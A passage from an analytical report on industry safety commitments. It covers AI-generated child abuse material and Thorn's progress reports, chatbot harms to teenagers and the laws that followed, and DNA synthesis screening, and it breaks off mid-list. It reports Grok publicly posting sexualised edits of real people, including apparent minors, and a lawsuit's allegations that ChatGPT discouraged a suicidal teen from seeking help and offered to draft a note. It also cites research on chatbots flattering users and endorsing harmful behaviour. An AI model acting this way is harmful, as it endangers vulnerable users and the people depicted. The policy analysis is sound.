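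### Testing without breaking the law

The most direct way to test whether a model can generate CSAM is by prompting it to, but if the prompt succeeds, the tester has created an illegal image. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating CSAM or attempting to, even to test a safety system, and that this limits what it can check. Google likewise tests only "to the extent legally permissible". In the September 2025 talk *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, Portnoff listed this legal ambiguity among the main difficulties in assessing image and video models, along with the lack of standard test data.

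Thorn's paper suggests an indirect test, in which the developer checks separately whether the model can generate adult sexual content and whether it can generate realistic children. If the model does both well, and is good at combining things it learned separately, it can probably generate CSAM too. The test is lawful in places that permit adult pornography, and it can identify a model that needs attention. It is much less useful for checking whether a fix has worked, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse exactly this combination, which the test never tries.

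Text is easier to test than images. Anthropic, whose models did not generate images during the period, reported testing all its models for child-safety risks. Google wrote more than 19,000 hostile prompts for text, image, video and audio models and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. Neither figure measures how close an image model came to producing illegal content.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal exception that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the IWF, to test whether models can generate CSAM. The proposal, an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act, would not compel any company to undergo such tests. A month later, Thorn and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a joint protocol for preventing AI-generated abuse material, from training through to hosting (Thorn, 2025).

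When Thorn called in October 2025 for governments to allow lawful testing partnerships, testers in the United States were still relying on indirect methods. The case for a legal exception is strong, since offenders can test a model directly, by trying to generate child sexual abuse images, whenever they like. An exception also needs limits, because otherwise someone caught making such images could claim to have been testing. A scheme that names its testers in advance prevents that defence.

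### What the progress reports show

Each company also promised to publish its progress. Thorn recommended that they all report every three months, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed, and the rest chose to report once a year (Portnoff, 2024, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). The three that agreed to report more often were among the smallest signatories.

The first annual report came out in October 2025 and covered April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer Thorn's survey or point to transparency documents they had already published (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025, *Safety by Design*). Those that answered the survey could choose whether Thorn would compare their actions with their promises, and the report includes this comparison for only four companies. Thorn did not audit any of the information.

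| Company | Evidence it supplied | What it reported | What Thorn found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Links to their own documents | No answers to the survey | No analysis |
| Anthropic | Links and survey | Found and reported 859 instances of CSAM in users' uploads | No analysis |
| Google | Links and survey | Found CSAM in training data in 2025, before using it, and reported it | No analysis |
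| Meta | Survey | Filters most training data; checks responses before users see them | No analysis |
| OpenAI | Survey | Screens uploads and outputs with Thorn's software and its own | No analysis |
| Mistral AI | Survey | Removes all nudity from training images; found no CSAM in uploads | Checks on outputs and on its image supplier |
| Civitai | Survey | Detected 338,292 abusive prompts; removed 282 models | Tests before hosting; matching against outside CSAM lists |
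| Invoke | Survey | Detected 3,302 abusive prompts | Checks on uploaded and generated images |
| Metaphysic | Survey | Had people review all its data; found no CSAM | Regular testing |

Civitai looks worse than Microsoft in this table largely because Civitai let Thorn publish its failings. A company that wanted to look good had a strong incentive to send a link instead, so an empty analysis is not evidence of good conduct.

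Even so, some of the failings are serious. More than 15 years after Microsoft gave PhotoDNA away, Civitai was not yet matching images on its site against outside lists of known CSAM, and was still seeking a licence. It did not test models before hosting them, and it was still working on safeguards for downloadable copies of an early version of Stable Diffusion, which Thorn names as the most popular starting point among offenders on the dark web in late 2024. Civitai blamed a lack of automated tests and computing power. That explains why it could not test every upload, but is a weaker explanation for why it kept hosting a family of models with a known problem.

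Some of the reassuring figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Mistral reported that it had checked 100 per cent of its datasets, but it used a general filter for nudity. Thorn points out that CSAM can look different from ordinary pornography and that some exploitative images of children contain no nudity. Invoke had never found an abusive prompt that its screening had missed, but it did not check the images its service generated, so it had little chance of finding one.

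Meta exempted some datasets from filtering, including those from platforms it judged to have standard protections of their own. One of its criteria was whether the platform publicly stated that it screened for CSAM. If such a platform screens poorly, the CSAM it misses can end up in Meta's data, much as CSAM in LAION-5B reached the developers who used that dataset.

Other companies also left known gaps unaddressed. In October 2024, Metaphysic reported that it had made no progress over the previous quarter because it was busy raising money. It had planned to start regular testing in early 2025, but had run only two trial exercises by the time of the annual report. Mistral relied on Black Forest Labs to generate images for its users and had not confirmed what that company did to prevent abuse. Mistral had signed the commitments but Black Forest Labs had not, which shows that a company's promise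 may not extend to its suppliers.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the year, concludes that safety by design works when companies apply it rigorously. It cites hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of models taken offline, but Civitai alone could account for both figures. More importantly, the number of blocked attempts rises when more people try, as well as when detection improves, and it excludes successful attempts. The summary also acknowledges that hardly any open models carry durable marks of origin, that model hosts and search engines do not consistently check for abusive tools, and that removing CSAM from training data isn't enough.

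Thorn's ties to the companies complicate its role as a judge. It wrote the standard with them, publishes their results and supplies some of them with software. OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier and hash matching, while Mistral had stopped using Thorn's service by the time of the report. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) reports that 86 companies used its detection products in the first half of 2026. Companies listen to Thorn because of this expertise, and nothing in the reports suggests that it went easy on customers, but an auditor with no products to sell would be more convincing.

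In August 2026, Thorn's index of progress reports did not yet list a second annual report, and Thorn's mid-year update that month did not mention one. The first report had appeared six months after the period it covered, so on the same schedule the second would have been due in October. Thorn's wording has since loosened. The companies originally promised to publish their progress, but Thorn (2025) now describes annual reports for those "who choose to participate".

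### Grok and the companies that did not sign

In the last days of 2025, X users began replying to photographs with requests that Grok undress the people in them, and Grok posted the altered versions publicly. Many of the targets were women who had posted ordinary photographs of themselves, and some were children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted in 11 days. It examined a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period and extrapolated to a total of about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

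The second estimate rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging people's ages. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so many of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. But even a small fraction of that number in 11 days would be far more than the 191 generated images that Civitai reported in a year.

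X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

xAI had not signed the principles, and several of them bear directly on what happened. A company that followed them would have tested for this use before release and checked each image before posting it. OpenAI, for example, told Thorn that it uses software to recognise minors in pictures and restricts edits to those pictures. The episode is therefore good evidence that the commitments left out a company that mattered.

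The Grok case is weaker evidence that the signatories do better. Researchers could sample Grok's output only because Grok posted it in public. Most other services show their images to one user at a time, so outsiders cannot take a random sample. X changed Grok within about two weeks, under threat of legal action in several countries, which suggests that legal pressure can move a company that has made no promise.

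For this harm, nearly every supplier is critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a user refused by ChatGPT can switch to a more permissive service or download an open model. A few large signatories therefore offer less protection here than they would for hash matching on social media.

### How much AI-generated CSAM there is

Published totals for "AI-related" CSAM mix several things, as the companies' own figures show:

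| What the company found | Example | Did a model generate an image? |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM in data collected for training | Google, 2025 | Usually not |
| CSAM that a user uploaded to an AI service | Anthropic, 859 instances | Usually not |
| A written request for CSAM | Invoke, 3,302 prompts | Not necessarily |
| CSAM that a model produced | Civitai, 191 images | Yes |

Invoke sent all 3,302 prompts to NCMEC as reports of AI-generated CSAM, although it had no system for checking whether they had produced images. Each report may still be useful because it identifies someone who wants such material. But adding these reports to Civitai's 191 images gives a total with no clear meaning, because it combines prompts with images.

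The same problem affects the national figures on a much larger scale. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had searched data gathered for training its models and found matches with known CSAM, mainly old photographs of real children that were already on the web. These reports show that Amazon was searching, as the principles ask, and that the problem Stanford identified remained, but they are not evidence of a fifteenfold rise in people using AI to make CSAM. NCMEC said Amazon had not told it where the images came from, which left the police little to act on.

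The IWF's figures are a better guide to what people are making, because its analysts look at the material. They found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Video generators improved greatly over that time, so a steep rise is plausible. The figure is a minimum because it covers only videos the IWF found and could recognise as AI-generated, and recognising them gets harder as they become more realistic.

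Thorn wants companies and hotlines to state in each report whether an image is AI-generated, AI-altered or neither. Anthropic, Civitai and Meta told Thorn they already label the AI-generated CSAM they report to NCMEC. If every company did so, and separately reported material found in training data, the yearly totals would be much easier to interpret.

### What the promises changed

The clearest changes after signing came at the small companies. In July 2024 Thorn noted that Civitai did not check the images its service generated. By January 2025 Civitai was checking them, though its software was right only 75 to 80 per cent of the time, and it had banned tools for undressing people. Invoke had reported 73 abusive prompts by October 2024 and 2,822 by the following January, after it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own. Publishing a list of gaps every three months may have helped,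 but Metaphysic did not make progress.

Nobody published what the large companies were doing before April 2024, so there is no baseline for comparison. Some of what they reported was older. Google, for instance, listed detection tools that it has offered to other companies since 2014. Anthropic reported that it was still setting up hash matching for its training data. The commitments seem mostly to have gathered these companies' existing practices in one place and added some pressure to complete them.

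Collecting existing practice can still help create a norm, because newer companies then know what others expect of them. Runway, a video-generation company that is not on the list of signatories, wrote in May 2026 that its approach closely follows the principles. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) calls them an industry standard. Runway has no obligation to Thorn but evidently thought it worth claiming to meet Thorn's standard. This is a claim about policy, and Runway's practice could differ.

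The principles have also influenced more formal rules. In March 2024 the engineering body IEEE approved a project to turn them into a recommended practice, and in September 2025 its working group voted to ballot a draft. Thorn says it also helped to get CSAM covered in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, under which they are asked to document how they remove it from training data. Thorn used the voluntary commitments to show regulators what companies could already do, although such commitments can also weaken support for regulation. In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals for strengthening American child-protection law, with advice from NCMEC, Thorn and two state attorneys general (OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026)).

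None of this produced the kind of evidence that Stanford's study did. Thiel's team counted something that LAION had not, and LAION withdrew its dataset at once. The closest a signatory came was in November 2026, when OpenAI released a classifier for finding new CSAM and published the results of tests on material from past NCMEC cases. It did this outside Thorn's reporting scheme, and announced the classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

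*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal of OpenAI's classifier caught about 61 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 85 to 90 per cent for the other racial groups. It therefore missed Black children between two and a half and four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to find the cause. They add that no other developer of such classifiers publishes comparable documentation, which implies that Thorn does not either. Companies that rely on other classifiers therefore have no published figures showing whether those classifiers protect Black children better or worse.

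## Chatbots, teenage suicide and the parents' campaign

The 2024 commitments on generative AI covered only sexual abuse, so a company could keep all of them while its chatbot discussed suicide plans with a teenager. Six months after the first companies signed, a bereaved mother sued over this kind of harm. Parents have led the campaign since then, mostly through lawsuits and state legislation. They had no tool like PhotoDNA to offer companies, because every dangerous conversation is new and may consist of messages that look harmless individually.

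### The lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in Florida that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a romantic partner, and that the company had offered it to children without adequate safeguards. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in principle to settle with her and families in three other states. The courts will therefore not decide in those cases whether a chatbot caused a death or whether its replies count as speech.

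Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, as Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* recounts. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from asking them for help and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Much of both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can keep recommending a crisis line and still continue a conversation it should have ended.

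The two sides disagree about the chain of causes, which Keck and Sikkink thought so important. The parents describe a short chain from a company to its chatbot to their child. OpenAI describes a longer one that includes an earlier illness and the user's own conduct. Chat logs help the parents because they record exactly what the child wrote and what the software replied, but people can't tell from them what would have happened without the chatbot.

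By March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides or psychiatric hospital stays, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026). In June a Canadian mother sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old. The group had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI, and California's courts have combined many of them in one proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

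On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of assuring the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. That may be easier to prove than a family's claim, because a state does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The suits also cover bad medical and tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that commit computer crimes, so the complaints already extend well beyond teenage suicide. All these cases were pending in October 2026.

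Campaign groups turned the families' cases into a policy demand. The most prominent is Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, apps and games for parents. It says nearly three in four teenagers have used AI companions, though that figure includes anyone who has tried one. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of several conservative policy and family groups, launched in March 2026 with a video of parents' testimony to Congress. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) reports that the group expected to spend at least eight figures that year.

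### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Character.AI both added safeguards after the families sued. On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It will require versions of several of these safeguards from July 2027.

OpenAI's software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as their stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. If the estimate is under 18, or the user gives an age between 13 and 17, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, whose protections the user cannot turn off. OpenAI describes this system in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers will notice and can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI is likely to hear much less about the more dangerous error, mistaking teenagers for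 adults, because those teenagers have no reason to complain.

**Parental controls.** A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as memory, and receive alerts in high-risk situations. Both must accept the link, so the controls help least when a teenager is hiding their chatbot use. Adam's Law deals with this by making strict settings the default and letting only a linked parent loosen them. The defaults turn off push notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day.

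They also turn off memory, the chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones. O'Leary argues that memory can help ChatGPT recognise a worrying pattern. Memory can also let a chatbot return to a dangerous subject and build on it. The law exempts information needed for a child's safety, and lets companies offer memory to 16- and 17-year-olds if effective guardrails stop the chatbot from returning to dangerous subjects and building on them.

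When software detects signs of suicidal thinking, the chatbot refers the user to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that Adam's Law will also require companies to alert parents. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does not always require this. A company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat must do at least one of two things: notify a linked parent, unless that could seriously endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant messages for at least three years, which will matter to families who later sue.

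There is a good reason to be cautious about alerting parents. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector catches 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| Among a million users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Show signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1,500 | 1,350 |
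| Do not | 998,500 | 9,985 |

Only about one flag in eight would be correct. Showing a crisis-line number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but messaging a parent by mistake can do a lot, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before contacting a parent.

**Limits on open-ended chat.** In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still make videos and stories with them. This removes the activity the families sued over, if the company can tell who is under 18. New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill that would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). California's two-hour limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager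 who reaches it with one company can move to another.

### How well the safeguards work

Independent researchers have mostly tested how chatbots reply to typed questions. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 replies in total. None of the three chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level, but at the intermediate levels they did not meaningfully distinguish greater risk from less. Developers had apparently trained their models to recognise the most dangerous questions, but not to judge the ambiguous ones that a suicidal person and a worried friend might both ask.

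The Center for Countering Digital Hate got a more alarming result in August 2025, when it judged 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT replies harmful. It had repeatedly sent 60 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It chose prompts likely to produce harmful replies and sent them through the interface for software developers, so the figure does not estimate how often teenagers receive such replies.

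OpenAI has reported better results from its own tests. In October 2025 it said that an updated model behaved as it should in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations, defined a good reply and graded the replies with software. Even so, it is useful that OpenAI acknowledged the model still fell short in the other 9 per cent.

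Single questions also differ greatly from the conversations in the lawsuits, some of which went on for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A chatbot could therefore answer every question in McBain's study well and still fail a user like Adam Raine. Adam's Law will require companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to explain why if they rely only on public benchmarks.

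Testing a chatbot with single questions about suicide can also miss flattery. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an official analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, cites a study by Stanford computer scientists which found that AI replies endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. The study was about personal conflicts, so it is only indirect evidence about suicidal teenagers, but it supports the law's restriction on excessive praise.

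Age prediction and parental alerts are much harder for outsiders to test. To test age prediction, they would need a large sample of accounts whose owners' true ages they knew. To test the alerts, they would need families' consent to watch what happened in a crisis. From July 2027, companies will have to file annual reports with California's Office of Suicide Prevention that include the number of crisis referrals they made. Like Thorn's count of blocked attempts, that number can rise for more than one reason, so it won't show whether anyone is safer.

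### The first laws and the federal response

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, in January 2025, before Adam Raine died. Newsom signed it on 13 October that year. It required every companion chatbot to have a protocol for suicidal users. When a company knew that a user was a minor, it also had to remind the user every three hours to take a break, and try to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for at least $1,000. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general chatbots too, because it depends on what the software can do and not on how a company markets it.

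Common Sense Media wanted to go further and sponsored a second bill, AB 1064, whose first version would have required developers to have their models audited for safety. Danny Weiss, the group's chief advocacy officer, compared this to crash-testing a child's car seat (Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*). Legislators dropped the audits and narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. More than two dozen organisations backed it, including California's paediatricians (Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*). Lobbyists for OpenAI and the main industry groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

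Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying that it could unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He had a point, because the bill would have forbidden companies to offer minors a chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. No developer can rule that out for software that can write almost anything. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a similar list of harms. A company can meet that standard without proving that its chatbot will never fail, though families and courts will have to work out what is reasonable.

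The federal response has been slower. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess and limit the effects of their chatbots on children. The orders were part of a study, which does not itself lead to penalties, and the FTC appears not to have published its findings by late 2026. In October 2025 senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It does not appear to have become law.

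In June 2026 the House passed a separate package on children's online safety, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, some covering chatbots, and several senators called the House version "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

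### OpenAI's ballot measure and its coalition

After the veto, Common Sense Media planned to put its proposals to California's voters in November 2026. OpenAI responded with a rival measure that largely restated existing law. Each measure provided that the one with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one (CalMatters 2026).

On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new text, which required age checks, parental controls and independent audits, and left enforcement to the state's attorney general. Its chief executive, James Steyer, said the deal would spare voters the confusion of competing measures. LAist reported that some advocates suspected OpenAI had sought a deal because it feared a ban like the one in AB 1064. If they were right, OpenAI acted to avoid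 stricter rules, which is also why Citron says platforms created their shared database of extremist content.

Other child-safety groups objected, and Common Sense Media met them in February. The measure went on hold, and its backers turned to the legislature. OpenAI then paid for a new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, to support the negotiations. The coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse a list of priorities, and several did not know OpenAI was behind it. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out (Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*). At least two groups withdrew, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to advance the measure.

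In March EPIC and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. OpenAI and Common Sense Media abandoned it, and Common Sense Media praised legislators' new bills, one of which became Adam's Law. In a letter of 28 August, OpenAI asked Newsom to sign it. The legislature passed it three days later, by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

Critics see an attempt at industry capture, in which a company writes the rules it will have to follow. EPIC argued that the measure was too narrow and limited families' ability to sue. One opponent told LAist that changing it later would have taken a two-thirds vote of the legislature, so weak terms could have lasted for years. Companies other than OpenAI are also trying to influence these laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are pressing states for wording that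 exempts some of their key products.

Others see the January agreement as a workable compromise. Padilla, who had no need to praise OpenAI, called it a "significant breakthrough" between child advocates and technology companies (Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*). The Assembly committee says the 2026 bills built on the measure's framework. Adam's Law kept the age checks and audits, and OpenAI supported it even though it lets families sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the law's main safety rules.

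The law did become weaker in its last two months, however:

| | Draft of June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to a linked parent | Within 12 hours, for a substantial risk of several kinds of harm | For a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, unless the company connects the child to a crisis line instead |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, the first by 2029 for existing chatbots |
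| Researchers' access to audit data | Anonymised data for approved researchers | No such provision |
| What families can claim | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive ones |

The law also exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032. Character.AI, the first company that parents sued, is far smaller than OpenAI and may well qualify. Trade associations had jointly opposed the bill as too prescriptive and burdensome, so OpenAI was not necessarily responsible for these changes. Hiding who paid for the coalition looks like attempted capture, but the statute looks more like a compromise. The groups that rejected the January deal probably did more than the deal itself to secure families' right to sue.

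### The trouble with checking ages

Adam's Law lets a company choose between determining each user's age and giving everyone the protections meant for children. The second option avoids age checks, but adults would be subject to the two-hour limit until the company knew they were adults. Most companies that offer general chatbots will therefore probably check users' ages.

Eichen and Leong explain that the checks will work differently on phones and in web browsers. On a phone, the operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up the account, and tells the app only whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. This reveals little about the user, but it is reliable only if whoever set up the phone entered the correct age. In a web browser, where this signal may be missing, the company has to meet a stricter standard. The attorney general's proposed rules would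 accept facial analysis, government identification, or a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the user is a minor, but not the user's word. Unless companies adopt the cryptographic method, many adults may have to scan their face or show identification before using a service in which people confide about illnesses and marital problems.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) describes age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation. The paper, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules, and favors transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. But parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents set them up, and those are probably not the teenagers most at risk.

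Bans could also cut teenagers off from a useful tool. O'Leary says that nearly nine in ten of the teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information or practical work. Lecher reports that the EFF urged Newsom to veto a separate social media law, arguing that it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The same argument is stronger against New York's ban than against Adam's Law, which lets teenagers keep using chatbots and expressly allows chatbots to give them information about abuse and neglect. Parental alerts may still discourage some teenagers from confiding in a chatbot. Nobody knows whether those teenagers would then talk to a person or look for a chatbot without safeguards.

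## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Since 2009, the largest manufacturers of synthetic DNA have had a common procedure for checking their customers and what they order. The parents who campaigned for Adam's Law were responding to children's deaths, whereas this procedure guards against a catastrophe that has not happened. There is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the American think tank IFP.

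### What the companies sell

A researcher sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence written in the four letters of the genetic code, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use synthetic DNA for many purposes, including developing vaccines and gene therapies. Some now make their own with benchtop synthesizers. IFP counts about 200 companies that make DNA as long as a gene, of which a third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU.

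A virus is little more than a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and scientists have published the code of many dangerous ones. In 2002 three scientists in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without any live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they had meant the work as a warning about terrorists. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the result was scientifically unsurprising but changed the policy debate. The cost of the materials has since fallen by more than 99 per cent, according to IFP's figures.

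Biosecurity experts focus on DNA partly because a DNA order is better evidence of the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes. IFP's paper followed a comparison in which its strategists found DNA more promising than any of over 200 other points of intervention.

Experts disagree about how large the danger is. Epstein and colleagues describe one camp that considers screening requirements largely performative, because research institutions already oversee their own laboratories. Another values screening mainly because it protects the industry from liability. A third fears that AI will enable many more people to engineer a pandemic. Sceptics have long argued that making a virus takes skills learned at the bench, not just a published sequence. That argument is weaker now that language models may supply some of the missing expertise. The absence of an attack could mean that the danger is small,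 that screening has deterred people, or that the world has been lucky.

### Smallpox by post and a standards war

Blue Heron Biotech, an American company founded in 1999, was one of the first to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens and toxins controlled by the US government. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every company do something similar. He also wanted a clearing house to investigate matches and contact the police about suspicious orders. The large companies came to accept screening but did not set up the clearing house.

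Two events gave companies more reason to act. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so loosely that it arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that they might abet a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, containing only 78 of the genome's about 185,000 letters, but the story showed that many companies did not reliably check what they were selling.

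That December a US government advisory board recommended that common screening standards be compulsory and that federal research money go only to buyers who used compliant suppliers. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no new regulator, but they did not finish it until 2010.

Seven DNA manufacturers formed a consortium in 2006, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five German companies formed another in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct under which human experts would review the screening software's results. In 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, offered a faster and cheaper alternative that compared orders with a prepared list and left out the experts. The journal *Nature* called this a "standards war". Critics pointed out that the cheaper method was weaker than the screening many companies already did,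 and its proponents withdrew it within months.

On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol closely resembled the German code, including its use of human experts. Members agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and comply with relevant regulations. GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, reported at the time that the five founders made 80 per cent of synthesised genes.

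### Advocacy or self-protection

The founders were open about their commercial interest. In Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, Ralf Wagner, then head of GeneArt, said the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record". One disaster could ruin the market even for careful manufacturers. The timing also suggests they wanted to influence the rules, since IGSC announced its protocol eight days before the US government published its draft guidance. In January 2010, IGSC described the two as largely consistent.

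The industry's screening effort resembles Citron's account of the platforms that created a database of extremist content to avoid regulation. But the consortium of 2006 wanted sensible rules in place before anything went wrong, because a badly written law had already exposed its members to prosecution. The protocol was also substantive. Companies that wanted only to look responsible could have kept the cheaper standard, and when the government's guidance came out in 2010, some in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than they already followed.

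With no bereaved parents or survivors to press the companies, scientists and a journalist supplied some of the pressure by showing officials what someone could order or make, and policy researchers worked out what to do about it. A 2007 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies set out options that governments still discuss, such as requiring companies to use approved screening software.

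Nonprofits later built screening tools that smaller companies could use. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological dangers, and the World Economic Forum called for a common international screening mechanism. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in 2024, now provides one as free, open-source software. The campaign is still tiny, with fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security, according to IFP.

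The large companies probably acted in 2009 to protect themselves, and outsiders supplied much of the warning and some of the design. But a small manufacturer has little incentive to protect the industry's reputation, because it benefits from its rivals' screening whether or not it screens its own orders. Advocates have mattered more in trying to reach these smaller companies.

### How a company checks an order

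Details vary between companies, but the procedure has four main steps:

1. The company establishes who the customer is and checks the name against government lists of people and organisations it may not supply.
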